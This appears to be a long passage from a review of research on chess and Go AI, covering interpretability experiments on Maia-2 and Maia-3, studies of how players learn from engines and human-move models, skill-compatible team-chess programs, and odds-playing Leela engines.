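In the second experiment, Jiao and colleagues left Maia-2's weights unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied it to part of the second attention block's output and obtained 16,384 features. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguished positions where it was true from those where it was false. They then multiplied up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back to its original form and ran the rest of Maia-2's calculation.

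In the lowest band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%, so the improvement depended on which features were amplified.

Steering might also have helped by adding new knowledge. When the researchers applied their earlier probes to the altered numbers, average accuracy rose by only 0.86 percentage points, just within the one-point margin they used for practical equivalence. As with the retrained layers, the researchers chose which concept to amplify, so the network didn't have to identify the relevant one.

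Karvonen had already improved a network's play in a similar way. He averaged its internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's internal numbers while it played Stockfish's weakest level. In games from the normal starting position, its score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but in games that began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A probe had classified 99.4% of the random-start games as low-skill, so the network was probably continuing them as weak players would, even though it could play better.

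### How the rating changes the calculation in Maia-3

Knowing a fact about the board and using it are not the only stages in choosing a move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how Maia-3's calculation changes with the rating. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. If *m*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the total change caused by the heads in layer ℓ, the average depth of the calculation is

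$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Litman looked at forks in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once. In the eight-layer network, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and a little over half a layer deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Growing confidence in good moves can't fully explain this, because the average also moved deeper for blunders, which become less likely at higher ratings.

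For knight forks, one early head contributed about the same at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700. If Maia-2 behaves similarly, at a low rating setting it still represents the basic facts about the board but does less of the specialised computation that turns them into a good move. One could describe this as a failure to use knowledge or as a lack of skill, and the probes can't distinguish these because they test only for facts.

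Monroe and colleagues examined the internals of an earlier version of Maia-3 more broadly. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on two of its middle layers and obtained 8,192 features. Maia-3 has a token for every square, so they could see on which squares each feature was active. One feature marks an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and another marks a square from which the player's knight could give check. Of the 38 features they describe, six have no clear meaning and a seventh is only partly clear. They call these results preliminary, and they did not test whether the features influence the model's moves.

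Even a causal test can mislead researchers about what part of a network does. In Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (July 2026), switching off one head in the smallest Maia-3 made the network abandon a knight fork in 62 of 100 positions. Switching off any other head in that layer did so in at most 11. The head looked like a fork detector, although Litman warned that every test had involved a knight move. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (August 2026) reported that switching it off had almost no effect on pawn forks. The head turned out to support useful knight moves in general and suppress pointless ones.

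### What weak play can hide

A simulated student, whether a chess network or a language model playing a role, can make a beginner's mistakes while retaining information that a beginner may lack. Maia-2 can still predict a pupil's moves, because its accuracy on human games doesn't depend on how it arrives at them. But it is poor evidence of what the pupil noticed, since Jiao and colleagues did not compare its internal states with people's. A simulated beginner could also make a teaching method look more effective than it is, because a real 1100-rated player shouldn't be expected to improve as quickly as Maia-2 did with a retrained output layer. A tutor, unlike a simulated student, should keep its expert knowledge while adapting its explanations to the pupil.

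A poor score under one set of conditions may understate a system's ability, so Jiao and colleagues recommend varying the conditions and testing whether small interventions improve its performance. But an evaluator who supplies the right answers during retraining, or points to the relevant concept, has to take that help into account when judging what the system can do.

Maia-2 blunders at low ratings because it learned to predict people who blunder. Its weak play is therefore not evidence of deliberate concealment, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim that it is. The experiments recovered only moves that Maia-2 already plays at its highest setting, so they reveal no hidden strength beyond that level. The concepts used in the experiments describe only the current board, so it remains unclear whether Maia-2 at a low rating also retains what it needs to plan several moves ahead.

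## Teaching players with engines and with models of human play

Professional chess players depend on engines even though engines predict human moves poorly, which is the best reason to doubt that a chess program must play like a person to be useful to people. Tournaments ban engines during games, so players use them beforehand to practise and test openings, and afterwards to find their mistakes. According to Jacobs, masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following engine-checked lines. In 2018, Carlsen and Caruana drew all 12 slow games of their world championship match, and many people feared that perfect preparation was killing slow chess.

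Younger grandmasters now look for playable moves that their opponents haven't studied. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, with a move that engines had long rated as flawed. Peter Leko, a former world championship challenger commentating on the game, had not seen the move in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out his replies without preparation, and lost.

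An engine can measure how much such a surprise weakens a player's position against the best replies, but the player has to judge how well a human opponent will cope with it. Jan Gustafsson, a German grandmaster and trainer, also warns against "hitting spacebar", the shortcut that plays the engine's top move. Someone who has memorised the engine's moves without understanding them can lose as soon as the opponent plays something else.

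These habits show that professionals find engines useful, but not how much engines improve anyone's play. Because every serious player now uses one, measuring the improvement requires data from a time when only some players had chess programs.

### Chess computers in the West and the Soviet Union

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studies a period of the Cold War when Western players could train with chess computers and most Soviet players could not. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had practically no access to one until 1989, because Soviet industry made none and a Western embargo kept out devices with microchips. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion, has recalled growing up without chess computers to practise against.

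The researchers estimated the effect of access with this model:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta A_{it} + g(\text{age}_{it}) + \delta_t$$

Here *y*<sub>it</sub> is the rating of player *i* in year *t*, and *A*<sub>it</sub> is 1 if chess computers were available in the player's region that year and 0 otherwise. The other terms allow for each player's usual level, for age, and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. The effect of access, β, therefore comes from comparing rating changes in the region that had just gained computers with those in the other region.

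Among 19,285 players active between 1970 and 2000, access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points. In games between Western and Soviet players, it raised a player's chance of winning by six percentage points. The size of the benefit is uncertain because these figures don't quite match. By the Elo formula, 11 points add only 1.6 percentage points to the expected score, while six more wins in 100 games would add at least three. But the timing supports the explanation that computers improved play. The two regions' ratings followed similar trends before 1977, diverged while only the West had computers, and converged again after 1989.

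Gaessler and Piezunka knew whether players could buy a chess computer but not whether they had one, so the benefit to people who trained with one was probably larger than their estimate. The players who benefited were weaker than the best machine on sale. Those in countries with few chess events gained more, presumably because they had fewer people to practise with.

A training partner should therefore be stronger than the pupil, but the study doesn't show how much stronger. Early chess computers played like amateurs at best, and only later models reached grandmaster level. A club player may learn no more from a program 2,000 points stronger than from one 200 points stronger. The study also covers only tournament players rated about 1800 or higher, so it is of little use for teaching beginners.

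Training against machines seems to have prepared players less well for opponents who blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to computers raised a player's chance of winning by 7.7 percentage points when the opponent didn't blunder, but by only 4.9 when the opponent did. They counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was among the largest tenth. They think that players who practised against machines saw fewer careless mistakes and so became worse at punishing them. Another possible reason is that a blunder makes a game easier for anyone to win, leaving less for training to add.

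Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a chess program might teach more if it sometimes blundered as people do. Human-move models such as Maia do this, but the researchers' data end in 2000, two decades before Maia. For the programs they studied, INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* recommends combining computer training with practice against people.

### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and from 2017 players could run free programs of similar design on their own computers. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. The moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, partly because players tried more new ones.

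*Computers and chess masters* summarises another study of professionals, in which Choi and colleagues measured the improvement. Move quality had been fairly stable until the first free program came out, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players improved more than older ones.

A rise after 2016 could have other causes, so Shin and colleagues also compared players who had access to the programs with players who did not. The players without access were conscripts doing the military service South Korea requires of men, who are mostly confined to their bases, with a short leave every other month. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), they measured the gap in quality between professionals' moves and a program's. Once free programs were available, the gap narrowed by 0.278 more for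 players with access than for conscripts (standard error 0.094). Military service had made no significant difference before the programs existed.

Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of free programs, access made no significant difference either. Players could study AlphaGo's published games then, but they could not use it to analyze their own positions. Analyzing positions with a program seems to matter more than studying its games, although the estimate for this short period is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

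These studies also use a superhuman program to rate players' moves, so players score well for openings they copied from a similar program. Such moves are probably better than the old ones, but copying them doesn't prove that players understand them. The conscription study is still strong evidence that experts benefit from superhuman programs, even ones whose moves most people would never have considered.

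### Taking lessons from inside AlphaZero

Players usually learn from an engine by choosing a position and looking at the recommended move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that players would not have thought to ask about. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. An idea that separates two such strong programs is likely to be advanced.

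In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers at each step *t* of the preferred line, **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>, and of a rejected line, **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>. They then looked for a list of weights **v** that solves

$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

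The condition means that, at every step, the preferred line has at least as much of what **v** measures as the alternative does. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps most of them at zero and the concept simple. The researchers could then search for other positions in which the same **v** separates AlphaZero's choice from the alternatives. These positions serve as examples of the concept, even if nobody can describe it in words.

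To filter out candidates that were of no use for teaching, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that agreed with the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained the student on some examples of the concept, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each one better than patterns from grandmasters' games could, and discarded the 27.1% of the remaining concepts that failed. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

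According to the 2023 preprint, the four grandmasters in the final test were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
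| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, the natural move brings a bishop to a good square at once. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a different square, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the natural square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one line, this lets White later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster chose the natural move but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing the analysis.

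The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from learning that the answers tended to be counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming is possible but consider it less likely with players this strong, and they call the study a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to rounds at random, but each grandmaster had only about 12 per round.

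The gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but because each change is a whole number of puzzles, those counts and that average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. This puts the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

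Even after the lessons, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move less than half the time. Some mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose another. One rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could try to hold on to extra material, while AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces. The method also requires pupils to work out the common idea from a few examples, without a written or spoken explanation. World-class players may be able to do this, but most club players would probably need a teacher.

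### What this player is likely to miss

A teacher of club players can use any engine to find the best move. It is harder to decide which mistakes are worth the pupil's time, and a model trained on human games can help with that.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict blunders, and it reached up to 71.7% accuracy on a balanced test. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from Lichess games that Stockfish had already analysed. Because the network needs only information available to a spectator with an engine, a program could run it during a practice game and warn pupils to look again without telling them what to play.

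Most such warnings would be false alarms. That matters less when a coach uses the network to select exercises, because a safe position that looks dangerous can still be good practice. The related network for common positions, which was right 76.9% of the time, could help a coach choose opening traps and endgames.

Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) describes a second tool, a free website that combines Stockfish's evaluations with Maia-2's predictions of how likely players of a given rating are to choose each move. One graph shows how these probabilities change with rating. A "Blunder Meter" shows how often players at the chosen level would make good, acceptable and bad moves, and a "Move Map" plots moves by popularity and quality.

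The table gives invented numbers for a position in which a pupil rated 1300 has just captured a pawn. The second column gives the player's chance of winning after each move, based on an engine's evaluation. The other columns show how often players at three levels choose that move.

| Move | Chance of winning | Rated 1300 | Rated 1500 | Rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice | 75% | 4% | 8% | 31% |
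| Quiet knight move | 68% | 25% | 38% | 45% |
| Pawn capture | 45% | 56% | 42% | 18% |
| All other moves | 55% | 15% | 12% | 6% |

An engine alone would correctly show that the pupil missed a rook sacrifice and lost 30 percentage points, but 96% of players at the pupil's level miss the sacrifice too, as do most players rated 1900. The knight move is only seven points worse than the sacrifice, so it isn't a blunder, and it is 23 points better than the capture. A quarter of the pupil's peers already find it.

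A sensible lesson would therefore start with why the capture is bad, since more than half of the pupil's future opponents would probably play it too. The coach could then show the knight move and leave the sacrifice for later. Every move except these two is a blunder, so from the figures in the table, the chance of blundering is 71% for a player rated 1300, 54% at 1500 and 24% at 1900.

The percentages describe which moves players choose, not how easily they could learn better ones. A move may be rare because it is hard to understand or only because it looks odd, and in the second case a minute's explanation might be enough. As the experiments on Maia-2's internal workings showed, a model's mistake also doesn't reveal what a pupil saw.

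The engine's 75% also applies only if the player follows the sacrifice with strong moves. A pupil who doesn't understand the attack may have a better chance of winning after the knight move. A model trained on human games to predict the result, such as Allie, could be more useful here than Stockfish.

### When learners can ask for the answer

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested how the timing of an engine's advice affects learning. They trained chess-club members for 12 weeks on the platform described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that there were 216 participants, all with at least a year of chess training and about half of them 18 or younger.

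All participants played against an engine adjusted to their level. In certain critical positions, the program displayed a notice that an optimal move existed, without showing the move. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found the optimal move or showed and explained it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, and those in one group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

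The group without the button improved by 64%, and the group with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that players used the button sparingly at first but pressed it every three or four moves by the end. The gap between the groups remained weeks after the training. Strong players also overused the button, and players who enjoyed chess for its own sake overused it somewhat less. One participant understood that using it "won't win me games against humans later on".

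Most of the harm occurred in positions that were difficult for the player but still within reach. Someone who presses the button there skips the effort that builds skill. The players with the button also completed fewer training games, so part of the gap may come from less practice. Every participant received automatic timed hints and kept up their usual coaching, and no group trained without AI. The trial therefore shows that answers on demand are worse than timed hints, but it doesn't show whether adding timed hints improves on a coach alone. PYMNTS's *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords* (2026) reports similarly cautious advice from Rita Atkins of FIDE's education commission, who says teachers should remain the main instrument in the classroom and introduce AI slowly.

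Players also make poor choices about which games to review. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 online players and found that they were far more likely to ask for an engine's feedback after a success than after a failure. Players did better after feedback on failures and worse after feedback on successes. Stronger players asked for feedback more often, so voluntary feedback could widen the gap between them and weaker players. In Gaessler and Piezunka's study, by contrast, access to computers had helped weaker players most. Riedl and Bogert did not decide who received feedback, so other differences between the players may explain some of these patterns.

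Experiments outside chess give some support to the idea that easy help slows learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a practice session. Those who practised without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those who paid a high cost for each AI request by 1.66, and those who paid a low cost by 1.32. The groups fall in the expected order, but even the difference between the first and last could easily be due to chance.

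According to research reviewed in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), learners tend to learn less when they ask someone else to complete a step than when they ask for just enough information to continue. The button in the chess trial offered only completed steps. Hints that stop short of the move might do less harm, as might delays or limits on the number of requests, both of which the chess researchers recommend.

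### The missing comparison

No known trial shows that Maia-style feedback teaches people better than ordinary engine feedback. The case for it is based on accurate predictions of what players do and a plausible idea of how a good coach would use them. Almost all the evidence that people learn from chess and Go programs is about engines.

The chess-club trial suggests that a human-move model might help most by estimating which problems are within a player's reach. The benefit in that trial depended on players working at such problems, and its program chose when to give hints by looking for positions with an optimal move. A human-move model could instead select, for example, moves that 25% of the pupil's peers and 40% of slightly stronger players find. This needs a test, because a move's popularity is only a rough guide to how teachable it is.

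A fair trial would give two groups the same positions and the same engine analysis, and show only one group how likely players at their level are to choose each move. A separate comparison could test whether a model of human play selects better exercises. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) used a suitable schedule in a study of engine explanations. On each of three days, 60 novices played three test games, three games with instruction and three more test games. A new trial should add an unaided test some weeks later, and games against people.

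The trial would also have to be fairly large, because both groups would receive good advice and the difference between them might be small. A trial the size of the chess-club one, with 216 participants split evenly, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations equally reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group.

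## Making a strong engine work with a weaker partner

Engines assume perfect play from both sides, so they can choose the wrong move when a fallible player moves next. To play well with a weaker partner, a program needs to predict what that partner is likely to do, but it doesn't need to imitate them.

Suppose a program can choose between a safe move with an expected score of 0.50 and a risky one that scores 0.45 if the opponent finds the refutation and 0.80 if not. An engine plays the safe move, because the best reply holds the risky one to 0.45. But if 70% of opponents at this level miss the refutation, the risky move is worth

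$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.695$$

It is the better choice whenever more than one opponent in seven would miss the refutation.

If the fallible player is a partner, the same arithmetic can favour caution. Suppose a sacrifice scores 0.80 if the partner finds the follow-up and 0.30 if not. An engine rates it at 0.80 and plays it. But the sacrifice is worth only 0.45 on average if the partner finds the follow-up 30% of the time, and 0.60 if the partner finds it 60% of the time. A safe move that scores between 0.45 and 0.60 is therefore the better choice only with the weaker partner.

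In general, if the next player answers move *a* with move *m* with probability *h*(*m* | *a*), and *V*(*a*, *m*) is the expected score after both moves, then the value of *a* is

$$Q(a) = \sum_m h(m \mid a)\,V(a, m)$$

An engine replaces this average with the best case when a partner moves next and the worst case when an opponent does. Models of human play such as Maia can supply the probabilities *h*.

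### Two forms of team chess

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether programs built on this idea do better with a weak partner than a superhuman engine does. Each team paired a strong program, the senior, with a weak one, the junior. The juniors were Maia networks standing in for people, and no human players took part.

In the first form, stochastic tag team, a coin flip before every move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and the two cannot consult. The junior may have to make the team's next move, so the senior needs to leave positions that the junior can play. The other form is hand and brain, a variant popular with grandmasters and amateurs. The brain names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the hand chooses which move to make with it. The senior was always the brain. Nakamura has said that when he is the brain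 for a weaker player, he often makes choices that suit his partner even though they are not the best.

The opposing team's senior was Leela, using a small network and searching 1,500 positions per move. The researchers estimated its strength at about 3050 Elo. Both teams had the same junior, so a senior that did as well as Leela in this role would score 50%.

The researchers built their own seniors in three ways:

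- TREE is Maia with tree search added. Its search uses only Maia's policy and value, so it expects everyone to play roughly like the junior. It makes no use of a superhuman engine.
- EXP computes the average directly. In tag team, it looks two plies past its own move, allows for either member of each team making each of those moves, and picks the move with the best average winning chances according to Leela. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its hand might make with each type of piece.
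- ATT starts as Leela's network and trains further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia, so it learns what tends to happen when Maia makes some of the decisions.

EXP is closer to an ideal than to a practical design, because in tag team it has a model of each of the other three players.

### Weaker programs, better teammates

The table gives each senior's score against Leela's team with Maia 1100 as the junior. The last column gives the senior's score against Leela in ordinary chess. ATT has two figures in that column because the researchers trained a separate version for each form of team chess.

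| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| TREE | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| ATT | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% and 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

Each winning score has a standard error of about half a percentage point. EXP's 66.5% as a teammate is equivalent to an advantage of about 120 Elo points, while its 14% in ordinary chess is equivalent to a deficit of about 315. TREE was the best brain, even though it hardly ever manages even a draw against Leela.

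The last row rules out the simple explanation that a weak player plays better with another weak player. A second copy of Maia is the most similar senior Maia could have, and it lost heavily.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

These scores combine two effects, since each senior could help its own junior or hinder the opposing one. Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. In EXP's tag-team games, the average reduction was 1.37 percentage points for EXP's moves and 1.16 for Leela's. But it was 3.37 points for EXP's junior and 4.21 for Leela's junior, although the two juniors were the same network. EXP's team therefore lost about 0.2 points more than Leela's on each senior move, but about 0.8 points less on each junior move.

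To measure helping and tricking separately, the researchers built two reduced versions of EXP. One looked only at the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but not plan for its partner, and it scored 62.5%. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it had no reason to set traps and could only help its partner. It scored 57.0%. Tricking is probably easier because the opponent being tricked moves next, while help for a partner must still work after the opponents reply. Much of EXP's success therefore depends on having a weak opponent to exploit, which a person looking for a helpful partner may not have.

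TREE and ATT relied more on steering the game towards positions that were difficult for the other side. When Leela moved in positions that TREE's team had faced, Maia then lost 4.50 points on average, compared with 3.60 in positions that Leela's team had faced. When TREE moved instead in the positions its own team had faced, Maia's average loss rose only to 4.85, so the kind of position mattered more than the latest move.

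In hand and brain, TREE chose the same move as its hand 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela. But TREE's instructions made its hand's moves about 0.2 points worse than those the hand would have chosen freely. TREE gained by making the opponents' replies harder. When its instructions made the hand switch to TREE's choice, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela's instructions did the same. Only EXP improved its hand's moves on average, by 0.3 points.

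### When the partner is not the expected one

Because a real partner's skill is never known exactly, Hamade and colleagues gave each senior a junior it was not designed for. Seniors built for Maia 1100 often failed with Maia 1900. TREE fell to 41.5% in tag team and ATT to 37.5% in hand and brain. Seniors built for Maia 1900 beat Leela's team in every test with Maia 1100, scoring 51% to 57%.

The researchers suspect that a senior designed for weak players takes risks that stronger players punish. In the example at the start of this section, the risky move is worth 0.695 if 70% of opponents miss the refutation, but only 0.485 if 10% do. If a program is unsure how good the other players are, it seems safer to overestimate them.

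The next test used models of 23 individual Lichess players as juniors. EXP did not have access to these models and used the Maia network closest to each player's rating instead. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was significantly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23. For two other players, the researchers also gave EXP the player's own model, which raised its score from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other. A general model of players at the right level brings a small gain, and a model of the individual could bring a much larger one.

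A senior engine has to suit the kinds of mistakes its junior partner makes as well as how many it makes. The researchers weakened Stockfish until it was about as strong as Maia 1100 and used it as the junior. The EXP built for Maia then scored 44%, worse than Leela, which does not adjust for its partner. An EXP built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. The results with Maia will therefore carry over to people only to the extent that Maia makes similar mistakes to theirs.

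### Tests with people

Nobody appears to have published a test of TREE, EXP or ATT with human partners. The closest experiment is in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), in which a program makes one move on a player's behalf and the player then finishes the game alone.

The researchers retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from games by people rated 400 to 2800 to predict both their moves and their results. Their method, Valuemax, picks the move after which players of a given rating should score best. They compared its moves with Stockfish's and with the moves people would have made.

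In simulated games from 500,000 positions, Valuemax beat Stockfish's choice by more than two percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Valuemax remained better when it chose up to half the moves for players rated 800, but only up to 5% for those rated 2400. Stockfish's assumption of perfect play is more realistic when the program intervenes often, because the program can then play the difficult follow-ups itself.

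Detecting such small differences with people could take tens of thousands of games, so the researchers selected 100 positions in which their network predicted that Valuemax would be at least 20 points better than both alternatives. Twenty club players played 600 blitz games against a program that imitated players at their level. Each game started just after the chosen move.

Players rated under 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's moves than after Stockfish's or typical human ones. At the lowest level, the gap was more than 35 points. Players rated 2000 to 2400 did equally well after Valuemax's and Stockfish's moves, although the network had predicted a large gap there too. Strong players can evidently follow up Stockfish's moves better than the simulation predicted.

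This is good evidence that the best move can be the wrong one to give a club player. The selected positions make the benefit look much larger than it would be in an ordinary game, where the simulations suggest a couple of points at most. The opponent was also the network that chose Valuemax's moves, so some of the gain may come from leading it into predictable errors, as EXP did, and not from making the player's task easier. The players also had to follow the advice, which they could reject in practice.

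Players can also do well with a partner they only moderately trust. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players, rated from 400 to 2200, play hand and brain with Maia, set to 1500, against bots close to the players' own ratings. The players chose their role on every move. They won 13 games, drew four and lost four. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated their trust in Maia at 3.0, their satisfaction at 2.7 and the team's cohesion at 2.4.

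Several players took the role of brain to limit the damage Maia could do. One began doing so after an early move lost a knight, and another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose. The experiment shows that human-like mistakes are not enough to make a program a welcome teammate. But Maia was built to predict moves, not to cooperate, and the experiment included no other partner for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would trust a skill-compatible program more.

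### What the weaker member can add

Chess players have also tried the reverse, with a person trying to improve on a stronger program. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and teams of both. Teams of a person and a program, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, although programs were already superhuman. Kasparov concluded in 2010, in a passage quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (2024), that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even a strong player who used a machine less well.

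In *Modeling the Centaur*, David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein simulated one part of this skill, knowing which partner to trust. Maia and Leela each proposed a move, and when they disagreed, a manager chose between them. In the first experiment, the two were about equally strong. Against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40.0% and Leela alone 35.2%.

| Manager | Team's score |
|---|---|
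| Stockfish, depth 1 | 47.8% |
| Best result with a deeper Stockfish | 50.1% |
| Network trained on the team's results | 54.4% |
| Oracle | 79.9% |

Stockfish at depth 15 would have scored 94% against this opponent with its own moves, but as a manager it hardly did better than at depth 1. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the curse of knowledge. Stockfish rates each proposed move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela play it. The trained network did better even though its input was only the position, not the proposed moves. It had learned which teammate tends to do well in which positions.

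The oracle chose after simulating how the game would continue, with full knowledge of the opponent's replies. Its score shows that the right choices existed, but is probably higher than a team could achieve, because that knowledge would help anyone choose between almost any two moves.

When Leela was moderately stronger than Maia, the team still did better than Leela alone with either Stockfish or the trained network choosing between their moves, but not when the gap was larger. The oracle still produced large gains at those larger gaps while seldom choosing Maia's move, which suggests that a much weaker partner can make a few valuable contributions that are hard to recognise. No people took part in these experiments either.

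The freestyle results come from a time when programs were much weaker. Correspondence players are still allowed to use engines, and Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that the vast majority of their games now end in draws, as do games between engines. A person therefore has little room to improve on the engine's result. People and engines can still combine their abilities by contributing at different times. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes teams that make a decision together from cases such as the AlphaZero lessons for grandmasters, where the machine contributes before the game.

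### Giving a piece and winning anyway

A program that can estimate which moves a partner will miss can do the same for an opponent. The clearest demonstration is odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without a piece. A normal engine is poorly suited to this because it evaluates moves against perfect defence. Every move loses against such defence, so the engine has no good basis for preferring the ones a person would find hardest to answer.

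*Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) invited anyone to play a version of Leela that starts without a knight. This version used a normal network with a setting called contempt, which makes the search assume a weaker opponent. The developers then retrained the network on knight-odds games against an engine that emulated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

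*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the search as well. It reports that Leela played queen-odds games worse when it searched for too long. Tree search gradually concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so a longer search models a stronger opponent. Joshi's method fixes the mixture of replies after a set number of simulations. If the first ten simulations of the risky move in the first example tried the mistake seven times and the refutation three times, later simulations would keep those proportions. The move's value would then stay near 0.70, whereas in an ordinary search it would drift towards 0.45. Leela's own moves still improve with more search.

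| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

These results come from games at queen odds against one fixed opponent. Joshi reports that the change also made the odds bots about 150 Elo points stronger against people online.

The next table lists results against strong players since March 2024. All the named opponents are grandmasters. The results come from Marcogio9; VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*; Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*; and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

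| Opponent | Leela starts without | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman (unofficial) | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
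| Jeffery Xiong | Queen (opponent without a knight) | 3+1 | 14–20 |

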